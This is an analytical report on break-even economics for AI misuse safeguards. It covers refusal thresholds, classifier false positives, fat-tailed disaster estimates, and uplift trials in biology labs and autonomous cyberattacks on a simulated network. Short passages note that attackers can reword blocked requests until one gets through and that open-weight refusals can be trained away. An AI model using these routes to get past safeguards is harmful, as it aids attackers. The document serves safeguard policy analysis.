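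In the break-even calculation, the benefit of delaying an attack depends heavily on what people do with the extra time. Moving an attack from this year to next year has a benefit close to zero unless defenders use the year to reduce the damage, for example by fixing vulnerable software or developing a vaccine. Sytsma recommends using the time to control the other things an attacker needs to turn an AI capability into harm, which may stay scarce after the models are widely available. For a biological attack, one of these is synthetic DNA. A company that screens DNA orders can stop an attacker regardless of which model they used.

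### When to refuse a single request

A company also needs to decide which requests its safeguards should refuse. Let q be the chance that the person making a request is an attacker, and H the expected harm averted by refusing an attacker. Refusing averts q × H of harm on average and loses (1 − q) × V of value to legitimate users. Refusal pays when

q × H > (1 − q) × V,

which is the same as

q > V / (V + H).

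With V = $5 and H = $1 million, the threshold is about 1 in 200,000. A company that follows this rule will refuse people who are almost certainly innocent, because it loses only $5 each time it wrongly refuses someone.

H is much smaller than the damage from a successful attack, because most attackers would fail even with an answer and some would succeed without one. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage and refusing lowers its chance of success by 1 in 10,000, H is $1 million. A $10 billion loss from a cyberattack is plausible, given that an accident has caused losses on that scale. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and RAND cites estimates of more than $5 billion in costs to US firms and about $13 billion worldwide. An analyst could use methods from insurance to estimate the damage from attacks that have never happened.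 Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should do the same for the most severe AI risks.

The threshold is higher for users who would lose more from a refusal. For a vaccine researcher who would lose $5,000 of work, it is about 1 in 200. An identity check can help such users because the company learns that they would lose a lot if refused and that they are less likely to be attackers.

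### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company handles a billion requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 0.1% of the legitimate ones. Each day it therefore blocks 90 malicious requests and about a million legitimate ones, or roughly 11,000 legitimate requests for every malicious one. The ratio is this high despite the low error rate because legitimate requests are so much more common than malicious ones.

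By the rule above, the classifier is still worth using. Before it runs, the chance that a given request is malicious is 1 in 10 million, far below the threshold of 1 in 200,000. A company that refused every request would destroy $5 billion of value a day to avert $100 million of harm. But the classifier flags 90% of malicious requests and only 0.1% of legitimate ones, so a flag raises the chance about 900-fold, to about 1 in 11,000, which is 18 times the threshold. Each day, the classifier averts $90 million of expected harm and costs users $5 million, not counting the cost of running it.

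The company could still be blocking too much. Suppose it makes the classifier stricter, so that it detects 92% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. The classifier now averts $92 million of harm and costs users $50 million in lost value, so its total benefit still exceeds its total cost. But the change averts only $2 million of that harm and adds $45 million of that cost. To avoid this mistake, the company should apply the rule to the least suspicious requests it blocks, because the average over all blocked requests can be favorable even when millions of refusals aren't worth making.

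### Assumptions that reverse the result

The original classifier's benefit is 18 times its cost to users. The table shows how much each assumption would have to change, with the others fixed, for the benefit to equal the cost.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost per false refusal (V) | $5 | $90 |
| Harm averted per refused malicious request (H) | $1 million | about $56,000 |
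| Malicious requests per day | 100 | about 6 |
| False refusal rate | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 5% |

Smaller changes can reverse the result in combination. If V is $10 and H is $100,000, the classifier costs more than it is worth.

The detection and false refusal rates are the easiest of these to measure, and both have a wide margin. V is less certain. Five dollars may be fair for an average request, but a biology classifier mostly blocks people who ask about biology, and some of them are scientists for whom an hour's delay costs more than $90. The company can reduce the loss by responding less drastically when suspicion is weak. In Patil's simulation, flagging some requests instead of blocking them cut the effective false positive rate from 13.8% to 2.9%. The lower rate doesn't count any harm from flags, which is reasonable only if they don't slow users down or create much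 work for reviewers.

H is the least secure assumption. A hundred malicious requests a day is 36,500 a year, and at $1 million each, the expected loss is $36.5 billion. If one attack does $10 billion of damage, the example implies three or four successful attacks a year without safeguards. Few people estimating p directly would choose a number that high. If p is 1% a year, L is $100 million and H is only about $2,700. The classifier would then avert about $250,000 of harm a day at a cost to users of $5 million.

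The yearly formula gives the break-even point directly. False refusals cost about $1.8 billion a year, and the classifier blocks 90% of attacks that would each do $10 billion of damage, so

p = $1.8 billion / (0.90 × $10 billion) = 20% a year.

If half of the blocked attackers succeed elsewhere, this figure doubles to 40%. The single-request rule doesn't avoid the uncertainty about p, because choosing a value for H implies a value for p. An analyst who uses the rule should multiply H by the expected number of malicious requests and check whether the total is believable.

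A safeguard that blocks 90% of malicious requests can stop fewer than 90% of attackers, because an attacker who needs one answer can keep rewording the question. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds is 52%. The odds favor the company if the attacker needs many separate answers, or if the company closes accounts after a few flags.

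### RAND's break-even studies of AI

RAND has published two studies that apply this kind of reasoning to AI risk more broadly. Jackson and Frelinger's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (October 2025) explores what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. It considers AI disasters from industrial accidents to human extinction.

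Prevention lowers p, while mitigation and response lower the damage D. Lowering D has an advantage when attackers can easily switch models. A safeguard that blocks 40% of attackers removes only 4% of the expected loss if 90% of those it blocks succeed elsewhere. A stockpile of protective equipment that reduces the damage from any biological attack by 5% removes slightly more, and would also be useful in a natural epidemic. If only 50% of blocked attackers succeed elsewhere, the safeguard removes 20% of the loss, and the stockpile would have to cost much less than the safeguard to be as cost-effective. For an event that kills everyone, there may be no response to fund, so nearly all the benefit has to come from prevention.

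RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026) uses break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in R&D could be justified across various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to the abstract reposted on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026).

Whether a program of this kind breaks even depends heavily on the assumed level of risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person. At that value, a research program that costs $10 billion a year breaks even if it prevents 1,000 expected deaths a year. As a rough calculation,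 if 340 million Americans face a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe over the next twenty years, the expected toll is 170,000 deaths a year, and the program needs to remove only 0.6% of the risk to break even. If the risk is a hundredth as large, the program needs to remove 59% of it.

Research also has to succeed, and developers have to use the results. Suppose the research has a one-in-three chance of producing a useful result, and developers responsible for half the risk would adopt it. Even with the 1% risk, the result would have to remove about 3.5% of the risk from developers who adopt it to break even, six times the 0.6% from the simple calculation.

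## Rare disasters and the expected loss

The worked examples so far use a single average figure, such as $10 billion, for the damage D from one attack. If rare, very large attacks account for most of the expected harm (a fat tail), that average depends mainly on how rare they are, which is hard to estimate because so few have happened.

### How the tail exponent changes the average

The Pareto distribution, or power law, is the simplest model of a fat tail. Suppose an analyst counts only attacks that kill at least 10 people. Under a Pareto distribution, the probability that such an attack kills x people or more is

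(10 / x)^α,

where α is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. With α = 1, attacks that are ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, so attacks that kill 10 to 100 people add as much to the expected toll as attacks that kill 1 million to 10 million. With α = 1.5, attacks ten times as deadly are about 32 times as rare, and the small ones dominate. With α = 0.8, they are only about 6 times as rare, and the large ones dominate.

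The average also depends on an upper limit, since no attack can kill more people than there are. For attacks that kill between a and b people, the mean is

[α / (α − 1)] × a^α × (a^(1−α) − b^(1−α)) / (1 − (a/b)^α),

or a × ln(b/a) / (1 − a/b) when α = 1. With limits of 10 and 10 million, exponents of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8 give about 30, 138 and 594 expected deaths per attack. When the exponent is 0.8, only about 1 attack in 12,000 kills more than a million people, but those attacks account for 39% of the expected deaths. When it is 1.5, they account for 0.2%.

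Take a safeguard that costs a company and its users $100 million a year and removes 20% of the risk. Counting only deaths, at $14.2 million each, it breaks even when

p = $100 million / (0.20 × $14.2 million × mean deaths) = 35 / mean deaths.

The table shows the break-even number of attacks a year for different exponents and upper limits.

| Tail exponent | Largest attack kills 10,000 | Largest attack kills 10 million | Largest attack kills 1 billion |
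|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The upper limit hardly matters when the exponent is 1.5, but when the exponent is 0.8, raising the limit from 10,000 to a billion cuts the break-even rate by a factor of 13.

Averaging past attacks will usually underestimate the mean of a fat-tailed distribution. Suppose the true exponent is 0.8, the upper limit is 10 million deaths, and the record contains 100 attacks. There is a 50% chance that none killed more than about 5,000 people. Records with no attack above that size average about 100 deaths per attack, a sixth of the true mean of 594. Roughly nine in ten of all possible records give an average below the true mean. The rest include an enormous attack and overestimate the mean, sometimes by a factor of ten.

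### Evidence from terrorism and epidemics

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied attacks worldwide since 1968 and found a tail exponent of about 1.4 for those that killed at least 12 people. (They report 2.38, the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than the tail exponent used here.) To show how strange power laws are, they point out that if Americans' heights followed one with roughly the real average, about 10,000 people would be as tall as a giraffe and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

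The September 11 attacks look less like an outlier if the sizes of terrorist attacks have a heavy tail. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people. They fitted three kinds of tail to the remaining attacks, the largest of which killed about 500 people, and calculated the chance of at least one attack over the period at least as deadly as the one in New York. The chance was 30 to 35% with a power law, 19% with a stretched exponential and 11% with a log-normal. All three fit the data about equally well.

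Reich and Porter (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tried a more flexible model and found that the estimated chance of an attack the size of September 11 depended on which attacks they fitted it to. The chance was 9% with the 853 attacks that killed more than 10 people, 1% with the 102 that killed more than 50, and practically zero with the 33 that killed more than 100. They suggest that very large attacks may have different causes from small ones, just as the most extreme rain in the southern United States comes from tropical storms rather than ordinary thunderstorms. That is a reasonable worry, but 33 attacks are very few, and the near-zero estimate leaves out the one attack of that size that did happen. Reich and Porter also acknowledge that the power-law estimates change much less with the cutoff.

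The exponent also differs between kinds of attack, which the worldwide estimate does not show. For attacks with attackers and targets from different countries, Clauset and Woodard estimate an exponent of 0.93, low enough for the upper limit to matter a great deal. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) reports that the power law holds within categories of weapon and of economic development, but not within regions or tactics.

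Epidemics seem to have much fatter tails. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, examined 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. For the deadliest third, they estimated an exponent of about 0.62. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less and no upper limit has an infinite mean, so they used the world's population as the limit. With that limit, the estimated mean toll was 7 million, over 40% more than the simple average.

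*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalyzed the same epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fits at least as well. Simulated log-normal data also reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) reports that a power law fits as well as a log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics.

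This dispute matters less for a break-even analysis than the phrase "infinite mean" suggests. With Corral's fitted parameters, the log-normal has a mean of about 11 million deaths, more than Cirillo and Taleb's 7 million, even after excluding epidemics that would kill more people than are now alive. A bigger problem for both analyses is that the historical record they use contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, presumably because it leaves out most of the others. The past may also be a poor guide to the future. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) found that the rate of epidemics has varied widely over four centuries. They estimate that the yearly chance of an extreme one could as much as triple in the coming decades as more diseases spread from animals to people.

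Wars, earthquakes and storms have exponents of about 0.5 to 0.65, according to *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016), so terrorism has a thinner tail than they do.

An analyst of AI misuse therefore has to choose which of these records to use. With terrorism's exponent of 1.4 and limits of 10 and 10 million deaths, the mean is 35 deaths, and the safeguard in the table breaks even at about one attack a year. With the epidemic exponent of 0.62 and the same limits, the mean is around 3,000 deaths, and the safeguard breaks even at one attack in roughly 90 years. The terrorism figure may suit attacks with explosives, but epidemics are probably the better guide for an engineered pathogen that spreads from person to person. However, Cirillo and Taleb fitted their exponent only to epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, and many biological attacks would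 fail to spread at all.

### The dismal theorem

If the tail is fat enough, the expected loss might have no finite value, and a cost-benefit analysis would have no usable figure for it. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this is a real possibility for climate change. His argument, known as the dismal theorem, combines an assumption about value with one about knowledge.

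An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. In the formulas economists commonly use, its value rises without limit as a person's consumption falls toward zero. Nobody knows exactly how likely extreme outcomes are, because the data are limited. Even if outcomes follow a thin-tailed bell curve, an analyst who has to estimate the curve's width can't rule out that it is much wider than the estimate. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with a fat tail. In Weitzman's model, the probability of disaster falls too slowly to offset the rising value of an extra dollar, so the dollar's expected value is infinite. In the model, people should then give up nearly everything they have for a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe.

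Weitzman did not recommend that. To get a finite answer, he added a parameter like the value of a statistical life, but for civilization as a whole. The result depends heavily on this parameter, which is presumably very large and very hard to measure. Weitzman (2011) later said he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem requires very strong assumptions, including that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, says that a society with such values would pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid no matter how unlikely it was to hit. Real societies don't behave this way. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* reports his example of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, which has a 1 in 100 million chance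 of hitting Earth each year. The US government was spending $4 million a year on tracking the threat. At $14.2 million per life, the expected loss of American lives is worth about $48 million a year. So $4 million may well be too little, but the right amount is clearly finite.

Nordhaus also shows how fat the tail would have to be. Suppose that, as consumption c approaches zero, its probability density is proportional to c^k and the value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−γ), where γ measures aversion to risk. The expected value of that dollar is finite if

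γ < k + 1.

Nordhaus estimates that k is around 4, or 2.4 for the very worst cases, based on economic declines in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Even if k is 3, γ would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which is higher than economists normally find. This evidence is weaker for unprecedented disasters, such as the collapse of civilization, because the data don't include any.

Another objection, especially relevant to safeguards, is that the theorem describes how bad the future could be but doesn't include any policies. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they are irrelevant to the choice between policies. Similarly, an attack that would kill a billion people adds to a classifier's benefit only to the extent that the classifier would make the attack less likely or less deadly.

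Nordhaus suggests a test, using building codes as an example. Planners might first decide how far to build from a fault by considering only earthquakes likely to happen at least once a century, then repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the recommended distance settles, they can stop. An analyst of safeguards can do the same by raising the upper limit on deaths. The break-even rate settles immediately with an exponent of 1.5, but with 0.8, each tenfold increase in the limit beyond 10 million raises the mean by about 60%, so the analyst has to justify where to stop.

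### Can an imagined disaster justify any cost?

Break-even analysis can't help anyone choose between safeguards when the assumed loss is so large that nearly all of them pass. An attack that killed all 8 billion people on Earth would cause a loss of about $114 quadrillion, at $14.2 million per life. If the $100 million safeguard removes 20% of the risk of such an attack, it breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 230 million a year, and nobody could show that the true probability is lower. A safeguard that costs a hundred times as much would break even at about 1 in 2.3 million.

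One response is to cap the loss. The value of a statistical life comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, and it gives strange results for a risk to everyone at once. For the US population it adds up to $4.8 quadrillion, more than 150 times the country's yearly output and more than Americans could pay to save themselves. But with a cap equivalent to 10 million deaths, preventing an attack that would kill a billion people is worth no more than preventing one that would kill 10 million. An analyst who uses a cap should report the break-even point with and without it.

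A safeguard can also raise the risk of catastrophe. A classifier that blocks biology questions, for example, may slow research on vaccines. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If the classifier raises the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 1 in 100,000, the added risk has an expected cost of $160 million a year, more than the safeguard's own cost of $100 million. This harm is as speculative as the disaster the safeguard might prevent, so an analyst can't fairly include only one. The two don't necessarily cancel out, so the analyst still has to estimate how much research the classifier blocks and how many attackers it stops.

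Separate break-even points for each size of attack are more informative than a single average. The table gives them for the $100 million safeguard, with a second column that assumes it stops only 2% of attacks. The 2% figure may be more accurate for the largest attacks, if only the most skilled attackers can carry them out.

| Deaths per attack | Break-even rate if the safeguard stops 20% | Break-even rate if it stops 2% |
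|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in 3 years | 3.5 a year |
| 10,000 | one in 280 years | one in 28 years |
| 1 million | one in 28,000 years | one in 2,800 years |
| 100 million | one in 2.8 million years | one in 280,000 years |

Someone who believes that attacks with 10,000 deaths would succeed more often than once every 28 years can support the safeguard without having an opinion about extinction. Readers can also see if the case for it depends entirely on the bottom row. The benefits add up across attack sizes, so a safeguard can be worth its cost even if it falls somewhat short of break-even in every row.

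### Choosing a decision rule

Analysts who agree on the damage may still disagree about p by a factor of hundreds. Suppose an attack would kill a million people, a loss of $14.2 trillion. A narrow safeguard costs $10 million a year and removes 15% of the risk, and a strict one costs $200 million a year and removes 20%. The table shows each safeguard's yearly net benefit, in millions of dollars, under three estimates of p.

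| Choice | p = 1 in 2,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow safeguard | 1,055 | 11 | −8 |
| Strict safeguard | 1,220 | −172 | −197 |

An analyst who maximizes expected value needs only the average p. If the three estimates are equally likely to be right, the average is about 1 in 5,900, and the narrow safeguard is better. The strict safeguard is better if the highest estimate has more than about a 53% chance of being right. So the choice depends on how much weight the analyst gives the highest estimate, which may have the least evidence behind it.

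A risk-averse analyst counts a million deaths at once as worse than a million separate deaths, perhaps because losing so many people at once could cause the collapse of institutions that everyone depends on. If the analyst counts the simultaneous deaths as twice as bad, the strict safeguard comes out better even with equal weights. But a government following this rule will pay more to prevent a death in a disaster than a death on the road, and may save fewer lives with the same budget.

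Some regulators instead set a maximum acceptable risk. Cirillo and Taleb note that Dutch engineers designed dykes for the highest sea levels they might face, not for average ones. Similarly, a regulator could require that the yearly chance of an AI-aided attack that kills a million people stay below 1 in 100,000. If p is 1 in 2,000, neither safeguard brings the risk close to that limit, and the company might have to withhold the model, whereas it needs no safeguard if p is 1 in a million. Cost plays no part in applying the limit once it is set, but whoever chooses the limit still has to consider the cost of meeting it.

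An analyst who doesn't trust any of the probabilities can look for a choice that does tolerably well under all three estimates. The narrow safeguard is never more than $165 million worse than the best choice, while the strict one can be $197 million worse and having no safeguard can be $1.22 billion worse. This comparison favors the narrow safeguard without weighting the estimates, but the result depends on which estimates are included. Replacing 1 in 2,000 with 1 in 1,000 would favor the strict safeguard instead.

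### What ordinary government values imply

The values governments already place on saving lives in road safety policy can justify large spending to prevent catastrophes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over ten years, that amount is more than 10% of US output each year. Jones covers AI's threat to human survival, including threats from superintelligent AI and from people who use AI to design a deadly virus. Misuse safeguards could remove only part of that risk.

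The optimal amount to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline case, humanity faces a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of output every year. In 10 million simulations with varying inputs, the average optimum is 8.1%. Optimal spending is zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1% of output, or more than $310 billion a year, in 65% of them. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

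The model's recommendations look too high. In the baseline case, spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The model appears to compare the value of a life with one year of spending instead of ten. An analyst can still use the $100,000 value of eliminating a 1% risk, which doesn't depend on the model. Spending 1% of output for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it breaks even if it removes 8.5% of that risk. With Jones's baseline assumptions, it would remove only about 3%. Early spending on a neglected problem might well remove two or three times as much, but nobody has shown that it would.

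Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes more generally, counting only American lives at the usual values. They reject a common argument from longtermists, who give great weight to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They think that argument would have governments impose extreme burdens on people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction.

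*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes? Longtermism's Limited Role* proposes a program that includes vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect the program to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valued at $7 million each and discounted at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion.

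Shulman and Thornley's figure of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgment, and they call it a low bar. The program breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points. They put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, based on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, so the program has to remove only about 3% of it to break even. If the true risk is a tenth as large, the program has to remove about a third of it, which is no longer a low bar.

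They also make a case that doesn't rely on unprecedented disasters. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century. If each one costs the United States $16 trillion, reducing the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year to the country, more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost. An analyst can use the same $16 trillion figure for AI misuse. If AI adds a 0.01% yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic of that size, the expected loss to the United States is $1.6 billion a year, and a safeguard that costs $100 million a year has to remove about 6% of that loss to break even.

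## Controlled trials: how much AI helps an attacker

How much harm a safeguard can prevent depends on the model's uplift, which is how much it helps an attacker. Researchers measure uplift in controlled trials. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without an AI model on a harmless task that resembles part of an attack, then compare the groups' success rates. Without random assignment, the people who chose to use AI might be more skilled or motivated than the rest.

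For a break-even analysis, the most useful result is the ratio of the two success rates, called the risk ratio (RR). Perfect safeguards on every model would prevent a share

1 − 1/RR

of successful attacks, which is 20% in the earlier example of 10 successes with a model and 8 without one. If the ratio is 2, they would prevent half, and if it is 1, they would prevent none. The ratio can also be below 1. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

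### Trials on paper and on computers

The early trials tested planning and knowledge. In a 2024 RAND exercise, people planned biological attacks with or without a language model, and the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy over internet access, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Those models are several generations old, so both results are mainly of historical interest.

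Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe those trials in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and note that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

Their own trial had 57 biology novices, who worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some for as long as 13 hours. Participants had either access to several leading AI models from 2025 or only the internet. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. (If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.) Novices with AI also beat experts who worked without it on three of the four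 problem sets with expert scores.

If attacking were only a matter of answering questions correctly, a ratio of 4.16 would mean that safeguards could prevent up to 76% of successful attacks. Even as a test of knowledge, the trial has some weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight problem sets, and they alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned to groups. But these weaknesses probably can't explain a fourfold difference. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so more practiced users might have gained even more.

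### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

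Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes, a difference of one could easily be due to chance.

The participants' partial progress favored AI. On one core task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. Using a statistical model that combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that under the model the true value has a 95% probability of falling in that range. They added this analysis because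 so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

AI made novices four times as accurate on computer-based tasks but did not clearly help them in a laboratory. A common explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text.

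Bad advice also played a part. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. On one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, and 12 of them completed the task. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

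Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had received correct advice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

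### A confidence interval that fits both conclusions

The confidence interval for the laboratory result is too wide to conclude that safeguards against biological misuse were pointless in 2025.

Take the earlier safeguard that costs $100 million a year and blocks 40% of attackers, where the expected yearly loss L is $1 billion. If no other model will help the blocked attackers, the share of them who succeed anyway is 1/RR. The safeguard's yearly benefit is then

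$1 billion × 0.40 × (1 − 1/RR).

The table shows the result for different values of the ratio.

| Success with AI relative to success without it | Yearly benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | $0 | −$100 million |
| 1.33 | $100 million | $0 |
| 1.42 (estimate from all tasks combined) | $118 million | $18 million |
| 2.62 (top of the confidence interval) | $247 million | $147 million |

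The table sets the benefit at zero for ratios below 1 because an attacker can stop using a model that hinders them. The safeguard breaks even at a ratio of 1.33, well inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with anything from no benefit to a benefit two and a half times the safeguard's cost.

A larger trial could narrow the interval, but if 6.6% of people succeed without AI, it would need roughly 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 1.33. Hong and colleagues calculate that with their 153 participants, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a near-doubling of the success rate. They had planned for many more successes, assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish.

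An analyst can use the trial even though its result is not significant. If the combined estimate of 1.42 and its interval are about right, there is roughly a 55% chance that the true ratio is above 1.33. Averaged over the possible ratios, the safeguard's benefit is about $109 million a year, slightly more than its cost. The decision is close, but treating "not significant" as "no effect" would make it look easy.

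A wide interval can also settle some cases. If L is below about $400 million, the safeguard loses money at every ratio up to 2.62. Anyone defending it would have to argue that the trial doesn't apply, for example because newer models help more.

### Comparing one model with another

A regulator considering safeguards for every model should compare attackers with AI to attackers without it. If a company is considering safeguards only for its own model, it needs to know how much that model would help an attacker who can already use other models, including open-weight ones.

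*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a comparison of the second kind, which the AI company Reflection made before releasing its open-weight model Beam. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for a laboratory task involving a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert scored the plans. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

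Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The many zeros partly support this, since a group without AI could not have scored lower. But ten people are too few to rule out rare successes. Even if all ten had scored zero, a true success rate as high as 26% would be consistent with the result. The Kimi K3 user who scored 56 may have been unusually able or found a way of using the model that others could learn.

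Refusals may also explain part of the difference between the groups. In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. Anyone who downloads Beam can try to train the refusals away, so a trial of a version without them would be more informative for an open-weight release.

### Cyberattacks

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on cyberattacks that AI models attempted without human help against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 runs that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and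 cost $168.

These results measure capability, or what a model can do under test conditions. Uplift also depends on what the same attacker could do without the model, and the institute did not compare people with and without it. A skilled criminal team might have broken into the network anyway, in which case the model would save the team time and money but add little to its chance of success. A person with no hacking skills would almost certainly fail alone, so nearly all of that person's success with the model would be uplift.

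GPT-5.6 Sol's failures provide part of the missing comparison, since they suggest that an attacker relying on that model would have failed against this network. But the AI Security Institute has not yet reported how other companies' models perform on the same network. In an earlier analysis, the institute found that open-weight models were closer to the leading models on cyber tasks than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind. If the gap keeps narrowing, safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra will lose their value sooner.

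The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. That is the right condition for estimating L, but an analyst can't use the results to estimate how often someone using the public version would succeed.

The simulation also had no security team watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). In April 2026, the AI Security Institute tested an Anthropic model on an easier network, also without active defenders, and cautioned that the model's success did not show it could attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy was much harder to break into, but a real security team might have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour attack.

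Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, at the 95% confidence level. All twelve runs attacked the same network, so they don't establish a success rate for others. Even a much lower rate could matter, because each attempt costs only $168. An attacker with $100,000 could make about 600 attempts, and if 1% of them succeeded against real companies, the attacker would break into about six.

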